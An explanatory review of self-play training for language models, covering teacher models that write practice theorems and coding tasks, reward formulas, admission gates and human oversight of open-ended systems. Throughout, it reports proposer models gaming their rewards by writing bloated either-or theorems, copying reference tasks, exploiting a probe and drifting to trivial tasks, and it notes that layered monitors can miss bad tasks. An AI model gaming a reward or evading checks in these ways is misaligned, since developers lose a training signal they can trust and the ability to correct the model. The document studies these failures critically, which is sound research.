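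These researchers want the developer to set an external goal, such as a list of theorems to prove, and to reward a separate teacher model for tasks that bring the student closer to it. They agree that difficulty matters, but many tasks of the right difficulty are still a waste of time, and a teacher rewarded only for choosing the right difficulty would not be penalized for setting them.

### Targets, a teacher and a Guide

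Bailey, Wen and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). They think that earlier self-play methods stopped improving because the proposer learned to exploit its reward, and that most experiments were too short to show this. They ran their own method, Self-Guided Self-Play, for more than 230 rounds, in which the models generated more than 6 billion tokens.

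Bailey and colleagues tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler checks whether a proof is correct. The 3,323 target theorems come from a collection of grade-school to undergraduate problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed problems that existing provers solved easily. Because translation errors can make a theorem false, they also removed theorems that a prover could disprove or that GPT-5 mini labeled impossible.

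The method has three roles, and all of them start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that already writes Lean proofs. One copy is the student. Another is the teacher, which writes practice theorems. The third, called the Guide, scores the practice theorems and doesn't change during the run. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the student hasn't yet proved, the teacher reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
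2. The student attempts every target and every practice theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The student trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The Guide scores the practice theorems, and the teacher trains on its reward.

The teacher's reward for a practice theorem is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

The first factor is 1 - p, where p is the student's solve rate. It drops to zero if p is 0 or if p is among the highest 30% in that round. The second factor is

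R_guide = relevance + (2 - complexity) + (1 - redundancy).

The Guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

For example, suppose the student proves a practice theorem in two of eight attempts, so the first factor is 0.75. If the theorem is tidy and the Guide rates its relevance at 4, the second factor is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. An equally difficult theorem with a tangled conclusion receives a reward of 0.

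Under this formula, though, the teacher can earn as much for an irrelevant theorem as for a useful one. A tidy theorem that has nothing to do with the target can get a relevance of 1, which makes the second factor 4. If the student proves it once in eight attempts, the teacher earns 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. The teacher also earns 3.5 (0.5 × 7) for a directly useful theorem that the student proves half the time.

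### Results of the long run

Bailey and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, using the best of three training algorithms they had tuned. They counted the share of targets that the student had proved at least once. To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted an S-shaped curve,

S(C) = S₀ + (A - S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where S(C) is the share proved after C attempts and S₀ is the share at the start. C_mid and B set where and how fast the curve rises, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Self-Guided Self-Play had a ceiling 7% higher than ordinary training, and it passed the ceiling of ordinary training in fewer than 80 rounds.

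Two other comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B student had proved more targets than the 671B version of the same model could prove with four attempts at each. But the student made about 1,900 attempts per target, counting those on practice theorems, and was training throughout. The student also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved, but it had 8 million attempts, while ordinary training had 4 million. The researchers also selected these targets because ordinary training had failed on them, so ordinary training was bound to score zero.

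Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that the student proved. As the student got closer to proving a target, more of the practice theorems written for it were suitable for training. We would expect this if the practice helps, but also if the student were improving for other reasons. Removing parts of the method gives better evidence of whether the practice helps.

### Removing the parts

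| Version | Teacher sees a target | Guide | Teacher trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen teacher | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, better than ordinary training |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary training |

Without the Guide, the teacher produced many more theorems that the student could sometimes prove. This is a success by the measures in the last section, but the student proved fewer targets. After about 4 million attempts, the teacher had begun to fill its theorems with either-or conclusions, which state that at least one of several things is true. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had them, compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length in the target set.

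In one case, the target was a theorem about a triangle whose proof required considering different orderings of its sides. Late in the run, the teacher with a Guide wrote a version that assumed one ordering, a sensible first step. The teacher without a Guide wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives.

Either-or statements are probably an easy way to make a theorem difficult but provable. For any real number x, x < 2 or x² > 3. Adding "or x + 1 = 7" gives the student another dead end to explore, but the statement remains true because an extra alternative can never make a true statement false. A teacher that needs a solve rate above zero but well below one can therefore keep adding alternatives at little risk.

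The evidence that the Guide prevents this is less convincing than it looks. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted the flaws, and instructed the Guide to penalize them, including conclusions with several unrelated alternatives. It isn't surprising that the flaws then became rare. The result shows that a model can enforce a rule against a known kind of bad task, but not that it can recognize a kind nobody has described to it.

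The Guide's effect on the student was also small. The two fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The Guide's effect is not much larger, and if both ceilings are that uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, equal to the effect. Leaving out the last 30% of the data also lowered the main run's ceiling by 1.6%. However, the full method was ahead at every point in training, which is evidence for the Guide that doesn't depend on the fit. The gap might also widen in a longer run, since the teacher's theorems had degenerated so badly.

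Showing the teacher a target made a bigger difference. The version without targets also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the version that lacked only the Guide. The version with targets did much better than ordinary training, while the teacher that saw no targets wrote many difficult theorems that didn't help at all. This is the paper's best evidence for setting the goal from outside, and adding the target required only a change to the prompt. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) extends the idea by training a student for a single target problem, on practice problems that a proposer writes based on that target.

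### Frozen teachers

A developer could also keep the teacher from degenerating by not training it. A frozen teacher can't learn to exploit a reward, which is also the main advantage of a random generator, but a frozen teacher can read the target and write something relevant to it. Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses a fixed Gemini model as the proposer when it trains on a particular problem.

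In their own experiment, the frozen teacher helped at first. But the student soon mastered the kinds of theorem the teacher tended to write, so each round gave it less useful practice. Once the useful practice ran out, the student was back to ordinary training on the targets.

How soon this happens presumably depends on the teacher. The frozen teacher here was a 7B model that started out identical to the student, so it isn't surprising that the student caught up. A much stronger model might stay useful far longer. The experiment shows that a frozen teacher can stop being useful, but it is weak evidence about whether AlphaProof's would.

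### When the student stops varying

The student can also cause the teacher to stop learning. Bailey and colleagues tried their method with CISPO, a training algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same task. The student's entropy collapsed, so it wrote nearly the same proof each time. The method then did no better than CISPO without a teacher.

Suppose the student has two strategies for a theorem, only one of which works, and picks each half the time. Its solve rate is 0.5, and the teacher gets a reward for the theorem. After entropy collapse, the student always picks the same strategy, so its solve rate is either 0 or 1 and the teacher gets no reward, even though the theorem is the same. When this happens to nearly every theorem, the reward no longer distinguishes good theorems from bad ones.

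The student kept enough variety when it trained with the rule in step 3, which uses only correct proofs of theorems that are difficult for it. Bailey and colleagues think the practice theorems helped keep the student's entropy stable, and that this stability made the teacher's task easier. They suggest that a developer who prefers an algorithm like CISPO could add an entropy bonus, as Mediratta and colleagues did for PAIRED, or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

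### Why proposers get stuck on artificial theorems

Long, contrived theorems had caused trouble in earlier systems. STP, a self-play method for Lean, used hand-written filters to remove inelegant theorems, and the proposer in another system, Minimo, drifted towards longer statements instead of deeper ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the problem.

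In this setup, theorems are points in a network. A student knows a theorem if it can prove it with at least a fixed probability c. Two theorems can be linked only if every possible student's success rates on them differ by at most c/2. A student that knows a theorem can therefore prove each linked theorem with probability at least c/2. It can find those proofs by trying repeatedly, and then train on them. In the simplest version, the proposer moves from each known theorem to a random linked one, and the process repeats.

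The first result is encouraging. The number of theorems the student knows grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that training errors are small enough and that, for any finite group of theorems, at least some fixed fraction of the group's links lead out of it.

But a student can know many theorems and still not know much mathematics, for example if they are all sums like 2 + 2 = 4. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of one the student knows, since it might reach these with a little reasoning. If two students each know six theorems, but the first student's are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has far more theorems within reach.

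The proposer also gets stuck in clusters of related theorems. Suppose there are six clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem has links to the other 999 in its cluster and to one theorem in each of the other five clusters. A proposer that follows links at random leaves its cluster about once in 200 steps. Until then, it keeps finding theorems that are new and suitably difficult but closely related to what the student already knows. Either-or theorems might form such a cluster, because the proposer can always make a new one by adding another alternative.

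Chen and Li's remedy is to choose steps whose destinations lead to different parts of the network. In this example, their proposer would leave its cluster about five times in six. They prove the advantage only for a special family of networks like this one, and assume the proposer can list every theorem's neighbors.

The theory shows that a proposer can get stuck even when it moves at random and has no reward to exploit. It doesn't establish that the same thing happened to Bailey and colleagues' teacher, which had a reason to add alternatives. A more varied proposer also wouldn't necessarily be more useful to a developer with a particular goal, since most of mathematics is irrelevant to any given goal.

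### Rewarding tasks that push in the right direction

The Guide judges a theorem's usefulness by reading it. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) distinguishes theorems that appear useful to a judge from theorems that improve a model's search for proofs. A teacher that trains against a frozen Guide for long enough could learn to write theorems that only look relevant. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, and suggest training it on data showing which practice theorems led to solved targets.

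*CompassPlay* replaces the judge with a calculation. Training on a task changes the student's parameters in some direction, which the task's gradient g describes. The developer also supplies reference problems with solutions, and g_ref is the gradient for those. If L_ref is the student's error on the reference problems, θ its parameters and η a small step size, then training on the task reduces that error by

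L_ref(θ) - L_ref(θ - ηg) ≈ η (g · g_ref).

The reduction is large when the two gradients point the same way. The proposer could also increase it by writing tasks with larger gradients that are no better aligned with g_ref. If g_ref is (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) scores five times as much as one with gradient (0.6, 0.8), though both point in the same direction. The reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.6 for both tasks. A task is eligible only if the student solves it in some but not all attempts.

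In the first experiment, a 7B model set its own coding tasks as in Absolute Zero, but with 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw, as the reference. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty, the new reward raised average scores by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, over three runs of each. The coding gain was large relative to the variation between runs, but the mathematics gain wasn't, even though the reference problems were in mathematics. The method also takes more computing, and when both methods used the same amount, the gains shrank to about 1.0 and 0.7 points.

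The difficulty reward was a weak baseline in mathematics. A single run with no training for the proposer role scored 48.0, compared with 47.7 for the difficulty reward and 50.4 for the new reward.

A second experiment used separate teacher and student models, with Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. This time the teacher saw a theorem that the student had already proved, and the reference was the gradient of that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match that gradient is to write the same theorem again. By round 39, 77.5% of the teacher's eligible theorems were exact copies apart from the names of theorems and variables, compared with 0.3% under a difficulty reward. By round 75, close or exact copies made up 96%.

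The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 - J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the one the teacher saw. Close copies fell below 0.5%. The student then needed 40% less computing to prove as many theorems as a student with a difficulty-rewarded teacher had proved after 150 rounds. By round 150, however, its lead was only 2,031 theorems to 2,010, and each setup was run only once.

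The teacher could probably still get around the fix. The overlap score measures wording, and R-Zero's proposer exploited the same weakness when it reworded a problem about chickens and rabbits to be about cars and motorcycles. In Lean, a teacher could add irrelevant premises to an old theorem, which would reduce the overlap while leaving the proof almost unchanged. Hiding the reference problems from the teacher, as in the coding experiment, is a better defense against copying. Even then, a task's solution might match the reference gradient because of how it is written rather than its mathematics.

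### Predicting a task's value from a model's activations

All of these methods require the student to attempt each new task several times. This is practical for short proofs, but one attempt at a software engineering task can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay with a method called PROPEL. They first collect tasks and record how often the student solves each one. Then they train a probe, a small classifier, to predict this rate from a language model's internal activations as the model processes the task. While the teacher trains, invalid tasks receive a fixed penalty and valid ones receive the probe's score, so the student doesn't have to attempt any of them.

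Wolf and colleagues describe the probe as predicting how useful a task is for training. In their coding and mathematics experiments, it predicts whether the student will solve the task one, two or three times out of eight. The reward is therefore still based on difficulty, though it takes less computation, and it has no connection to an outside goal. In principle, a developer with enough examples could train a probe to predict something else, such as measured progress.

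The method works for reaching a target level of difficulty. For a 3B student, the share of coding tasks in the desired range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. When the teacher trained on the student's actual attempts, the share reached only 14.0% and training took more than twice as many attempts. The result is surprisingly good given that the probes were right only 59% to 66% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. However, the main measure of success was the share of tasks in the range, not how much a student improved by training on them.

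The teacher can't raise its score by changing its own activations, because the probe reads a frozen model's activations. But it can produce tasks that the probe overrates or repeat one kind of task that scores well, and it did both. After training, about 74% of its coding tasks for the 3B student were about sorting and ordering, whereas the most common topic before training had accounted for 32%.

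In the software engineering test, the teacher planted bugs in real programs for the student to fix. During training, the share of bugs in unfamiliar programs that the student fixed in some but not all attempts doubled, from 9.8% to 19.6%. The share that it never fixed rose from 18% to 61%. The teacher learned to avoid bugs that were too easy much better than it learned to avoid bugs that were too hard.

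Wolf and colleagues tried two repairs. Using the lower of two probes' scores left 69% of the 3B student's tasks on one topic. They also trained an extra probe on valid tasks that the first probe had overrated, and again used the lower of the two scores. In a single run, this brought the most common topic back to 32% of tasks, and 15.3% of tasks were in the desired range. When the extra probe alone set the reward, the teacher switched to trivial text exercises. The student then solved 89% of all its tasks on every attempt, and only 1.8% were in the desired range.

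The probe's predictions also reflect the student as it was when the researchers collected the data. As the student trains on the tasks, those predictions will become outdated, and the probe will need new data.

### Paying the teacher for progress

The most direct solution is to train the student on the teacher's tasks and see whether it gets better. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this with a method called SOAR. The goal is a set of mathematics problems that a 3B Llama model failed 128 times in a row, so ordinary training has almost nothing to reinforce. The teacher and the student both start as copies of that model. The method repeats these steps:

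1. The teacher writes questions with answers, without seeing any of the hard problems, and the program divides them into several small datasets.
2. For each dataset, a copy of the student trains on it for a few steps.
3. Each copy attempts a sample of the hard problems. Its improvement over the original student is the teacher's reward for that dataset.
4. If the average reward stays high enough for several rounds, the copy that trained on the best dataset becomes the new student.

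Sundaram and colleagues then added the questions behind these promotions to training on the hard problems. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, this raised the chance of solving a test problem at least once in 32 attempts by 9.3 percentage points on MATH, about doubling it, and by 4.2 points on HARP. Both are collections of competition problems. Spending extra computing on the hard problems alone didn't produce the same gains.

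The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. This supports using a separate teacher, because it suggests that a model can learn to write useful practice problems without being able to solve the hard problems they prepare a student for. Similarly, someone who can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write exercises on the chain rule.

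Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a reward that peaks when the student solves a question half the time. These teachers lost about 70% of the original model's variety, while those rewarded for progress kept it. Students of the teachers rewarded for difficulty also had less consistent results, and some collapsed.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-formed, varied questions matter more than correct answers for a student that is stuck. Of the questions that led to promotions, 63% made mathematical sense but only 33% had correct answers. Teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet their students did worse. Huang and colleagues similarly found that wrong labels weren't the main cause of R-Zero's decline. This also means the reward gives the teacher little incentive to be accurate. If wrong answers harmed the student in an area that the hard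 problems don't cover, the reward wouldn't reflect the harm.

SOAR requires a lot of compute, because every reward takes several training runs. *CompassPlay* reports an attempt to reproduce it for coding tasks, with 16 short training runs per round. The 256 tasks in a round shared only two to four different rewards, so a useless task in a good dataset got the same reward as a useful one. After 20 rounds, the student's coding score was lower than at the start. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because it comes from a single run that differed from the original method in five ways, but it shows how little information the teacher gets for the compute used.

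A teacher rewarded for its student's progress can still exploit the way the developer measures that progress. For instance, it might raise the student's score by teaching it which kinds of answer are common in the hard problems, without teaching it to solve them. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) examines a similar problem in models that tutor people, using a language model as a stand-in for the pupil. It concludes that learning gain is the right thing to reward but isn't enough, because the choice of measurement determines whether the tutor does better by teaching or by giving away answers. It also warns that a tutor trained with a single fixed pupil may adapt to that pupil's mistakes, and recommends training with a varied group.

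## The case for outside checks on which tasks are admitted

Some researchers accept that models that propose training tasks will exploit their rewards. They would let models propose any task, but require a program or person that training can't alter to decide which tasks to admit.

The rival view is that a well-designed reward is enough. If bad tasks earn little, the proposer should learn to stop writing them, and the student should learn little from the ones that remain. Most attempts to stop self-play from collapsing adjust the reward, for instance by penalizing the student's confident wrong answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues directly compared the effects of the reward and the gate that admits tasks.

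### The gate experiment

One 4B model both writes Python programs and predicts their outputs, a setup similar to Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. With the gate on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs without an error and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response the software can parse enters the pool.

The student's reward also comes in two versions. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency reward is the share of the student's 16 attempts that give the same answer. If 12 of them answer 7, each of those 12 earns 0.75, whether or not 7 is right.

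The proposer always earns 1 - p. A grounded proposer's p is the share of answers that match Python's output, while an ungrounded proposer's p is the share that match the proposer's own prediction.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language they designed, which the model can't have seen before. It has 15 operators for arithmetic, comparison and choosing between two values. A typical expression is MAX(x, ADD(x, y)). Every expression that runs returns exactly one whole number. In this version, the gate admits an expression only if it returns a value for each of 25 test inputs.

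The table gives the student's accuracy on new problems of the kind it trained on.

| Gate | Proposer | Student's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
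| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every student learned with the gate on and collapsed with it off. The reward made much less difference. In the third run with the gate on, neither role's reward depended on a correct answer, yet the student came within four points of the best result. Python's only role in that run was to reject programs that crashed or gave unstable outputs. The results split the same way when the students inferred inputs from outputs and when they wrote code.

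### Two routes to collapse

A student with a self-consistency reward can get the maximum by giving the same answer every time. All 16 attempts then get a reward of 1, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to train on, even if the answer is wrong. Pu and colleagues tracked this by measuring the gap between the student's self-consistency reward and its accuracy on the training tasks. In Python without the gate, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the student's answers nearly always agreed with each other and were almost never right.

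Pu and colleagues found that once the student had settled into a false consensus, bad tasks received higher rewards than good ones, because the student's answers agreed most easily on ambiguous tasks. The reward therefore did not limit the damage by itself, as we might expect it to if vague or broken tasks produced scattered answers. With the gate on, the student's most common answer was presumably right often enough that rewarding agreement moved the student towards correct answers.

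Students with a grounded reward collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on things that aren't in the code, such as the order in which Python happens to print a set of words. A student can reason correctly about such a program and still earn 0 because Python printed a different possible output. This explains why the student would stop improving, but it explains less convincingly why the student lost the ability it started with and fell from 14% to under 1%.

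The small language has no ambiguous programs, which closes the second route. Without the gate, students with self-consistency rewards still collapsed there, though less completely. Students with grounded rewards stayed close to their starting accuracy of 53%, ending at 50% and 58%. Pu and colleagues conclude that the language made the gate redundant by making every task well-defined. Stability therefore doesn't require a separate gate when the environment already rules out ambiguity and the student's reward depends on true answers.

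Each score for the small language comes from 150 test problems, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The 58% score without a gate is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the 60% to 63% scores with one.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In Python, when the gate was off and the student had a self-consistency reward, the student collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the clean, well-structured programs that a proposer writes when it is scored against true outputs. The student quickly settles on a shared answer to these programs, and its reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. With the gate on, a student trained with the same two rewards scored 67%.

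It makes sense that true answers in the proposer's reward don't help a student whose own reward ignores them. The claim that they do harm is less well supported. Both students ended near zero, so the evidence is a difference in how fast they got there. In the small language, the student with the grounded proposer did better, finishing at 38% against 18%. The explanation for the harm also conflicts with the account of the first route to collapse, in which false agreement comes most easily on ambiguous tasks, not clean ones.

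Pu and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each configuration. The only random seed they list is for a later experiment, and all the results come from one model. Chance is unlikely to explain why four Python runs all fell below 1% while three others reached at least 67%, but it could easily explain why one run collapsed somewhat sooner than another.

### A leaking gate

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that lets each bad program through with a fixed probability, the leak rate. Both roles were ungrounded in these runs. At a leak rate of 5%, the student's accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between agreement and correctness on its training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. The gap was therefore an earlier sign of trouble than accuracy.

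The problem was even harder to see in a broader average over several kinds of test. At a leak rate of 40%, the student averaged 32.9%, slightly above the untrained model's 31.3% but far below the 61.9% achieved with a strict gate. A developer who compared the student only with the untrained model would have seen nothing wrong.

Measuring the gap requires true answers. A developer who has them for every task could use them as the reward. If they are hard to get, checking a small sample of tasks might be enough to see the gap widen.

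If nine in ten proposed tasks are bad, a filter that admits only 5% of the bad ones still makes almost a third of the admitted tasks bad. Training on a fixed set of tasks seems less sensitive to errors. Pu and colleagues cite work by Plesner and colleagues in which a verifier with up to 15% label errors still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. Pu and colleagues think self-play is more fragile because admitted bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next.

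They also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a run that stayed strict. They conclude that loosening the gate is harmful even after training has stabilized. But the run that leaked 5% from the beginning ended at about 66.8%. It is hard to see why a late leak would do so much more harm than a constant one, so the difference may reflect large variation between runs.

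A strict gate doesn't keep the student improving forever. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and progress stopped once the student had exhausted the older tasks. Leaking didn't help either. Pu and colleagues blame the proposer's limited supply of new problems at the right difficulty and suggest adding tasks from outside.

### What a gate leaves to the reward

This gate checks only that a task is well-defined, so useless tasks can get through. A program that returns its input unchanged will always pass, and so will a long calculation whose last digit the student can only guess. The teacher in Bailey and colleagues' study wrote bloated either-or theorems, and Lean accepted them. Usefulness has to come from something else, whether the proposer's reward, an outside goal or a second gate.

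The experiment also doesn't refute the rival view that the right reward would be enough without a gate. Pu and colleagues did only four runs without a gate, covering two rewards for the student and one formula for the proposer, measured in two ways. They didn't test regret, a Guide or any of the recent rewards designed to prevent collapse.

A better argument for gates is that they remove bad tasks before the student trains on them. A penalty makes bad tasks rarer in future, but by then the student may already have trained on the current ones. A developer can use both.

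### Proof as a gate

Running a program twice can establish what it prints. It can't establish that a program the student wrote is correct. Developers usually check such programs with a handful of tests, which a wrong program can pass. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, use mathematical proof instead. Each round has four steps:

1. The student receives specifications, which define the allowed inputs and what must be true of the output. It makes ten attempts at each, writing a program in the language Rust together with a proof that the program meets the specification.
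2. A tool called Verus checks each proof. If it accepts one, the program is correct for every allowed input.
3. The student trains on accepted solutions only, at most one per specification.
4. The proposer sees 12 earlier specifications, labeled from easy to impossible according to the student's solve rate, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. A version of Verus that ignores the program discards the invalid ones.

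Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof. The student trains only on accepted solutions, so it isn't penalized when this happens. The proposer in this system has no reward to exploit, because it adapts only through the examples in its prompt.

Wilf and colleagues trained a 3B model with five random seeds, starting from 274 specifications that earlier researchers had translated from human-written problems. They never showed the model a human solution. The table shows how often the model succeeded on the first attempt, on those specifications and on two collections it didn't train on.

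| Training | Starting set | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new specifications | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full method | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Full method without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without proof checking, the new specifications were of little or no use. Checking the specifications mattered much less. Only 47.7% of the distinct ones were valid, but removing this check only doubled the computing needed for the student's attempts. The student can't produce an accepted solution to an invalid specification, so invalid ones never reached its training data. A strict check on answers can therefore provide much of the protection of a check on tasks, at least when the student trains only on its successes.

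However, a proof doesn't make a specification sensible. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Verus would accept the proof. The proposer also had only loose control over difficulty. The student solved 55% of the specifications meant to be easy and 36% of those meant to be hard.

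People supplied only the starting problems, so the method required little human labor. But it needs tasks that someone can specify exactly, and few outside programming and mathematics meet that requirement.

### Anchors in human material

Two groups have tried using human-written text to guide the proposer when it writes questions in ordinary language. This is weaker control than a gate because it influences what the proposer writes but doesn't reject any questions.

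*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, a version of R-Zero, in which the student's majority vote supplies the answers. In R-Few, the proposer receives up to five human examples before it writes a question. The student trains on human and generated questions that it solves between 30% and 70% of the time, and the human questions carry extra weight.

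*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents instead of examples. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model then answers as the student, without seeing the passage. The reference answer comes from a human text instead of a vote, and the proposer's access to the passage makes it easier to write challenging questions.

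Yu and colleagues compared average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. They took the SPICE results from Liu and colleagues' paper. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full collection from which R-Few draws its examples.

| Training | Human material | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
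| R-Few | about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A small amount of human material seems to help a lot, especially for the larger model. It also kept the length and variety of R-Few's questions steady. In contrast, R-Zero's score for variety of wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, and recovered only because its questions became extremely long.

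The table can't show how much of R-Few's gain came from anchoring the proposer, because the student also trained directly on the human examples. Yu and colleagues didn't test a student trained on those 11,600 examples alone. But leaving the proposer untrained lowered the 8B model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0, so the generated questions probably contributed some of the gain.

The evidence that documents help is more direct. In a comparison on the 4B model, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without. The choice of documents also steered what the student learned:

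| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

This gives a developer some control over the training distribution without writing or reviewing any tasks. Yu and colleagues similarly found that human examples from a subject tended to help most in that subject.

But SPICE has no outside check that an answer is right. A question counts as valid if it is correctly formatted and the software can parse it. An early question about a passage on the solar system asked for the Moon's diameter. By step 480, the proposer was using the same passage to invent an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses and ask how far away its star was. The answer is a figure from the passage, but it is correct only if the proposer got the geometry right when it made up the rest of the question.

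The proposer's reward doesn't fill this hole. For a valid question it is

exp(-(v - 0.25)² / 0.02),

where v = p(1-p), the learnability of the question. The reward is 1 when the student succeeds half the time. Many of the questions are multiple choice with four options. If the student can only guess, p is about 0.25, v is 0.1875, and the proposer still earns 0.82.

Even so, Liu and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that rewards matter. When they kept the documents and changed only the proposer's reward, the 4B model's overall score ranged from 40.7 with Absolute Zero's formula to 44.9 with their own. Removing the documents made a smaller difference.

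Neither method required much new human work, because both draw on existing material. Commissioning 11,600 tasks instead would cost between $2.3 million and $23 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task in Barber and Denain's interviews, although short questions with answers should be cheaper than the tasks those prices refer to.

### People as the gate

So far the gate has been there to help the student learn. There is also a safety argument for outside control, which applies even when learning goes well. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) makes this argument for open-ended search, in which a system keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. A self-play system that invents its own tasks indefinitely would be an example.

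In ordinary training, the reward describes fairly directly what the designer wants, whereas in open-ended search the designer sets up incentives and hopes that something good emerges. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy. Evolution shows how indirect this kind of control can be. It selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control. Small changes in the starting conditions may also have large, unpredictable effects.

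Ecoffet and colleagues hope that people can stay involved while the search runs. People could select which products the search builds on, change the incentives, or stop an agent before it does harm. It is somewhat encouraging that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but human intervention can also backfire. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads devastated local wildlife without controlling the pest.

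*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adds that approval can go out of date. Under its definition, a system is open-ended only if it keeps producing things that become harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed. A reviewer who approves such a system today therefore learns little about what it will produce next year. The paper proposes, among other measures, that people filter which products pass into the next round.

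One objection to outside checks is that people can't review tasks at this scale, and both papers concede this. Ecoffet and colleagues write that search with human input can be "intractably expensive". Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. At one minute per iteration, a reviewer would need more than eight years of full-time work. The outputs may also become too complex for a person to judge in a minute, or at all.

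Both papers suggest ways to oversee more with limited human attention. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a model to predict human preferences and using it to guide the search. Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight, in which monitors that need few resources screen everything and pass suspicious cases to reviewers that need more. They also suggest limiting how much more complex each new product can be than the last.

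These ideas are sensible, but they lose part of the appeal of human control. A model of human preferences is another trained model, and a proposer can learn to exploit it, as Wolf and colleagues' teacher exploited a probe. In a layered system, people never see the bad tasks that the monitors miss.

Tight control also has drawbacks. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society with free and open research to one where a central agency decides what scientists may study. The agency would prevent some dangerous discoveries, but probably also most of the useful ones. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance, and they make few confident recommendations.

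### How Anthropic checks its training environments

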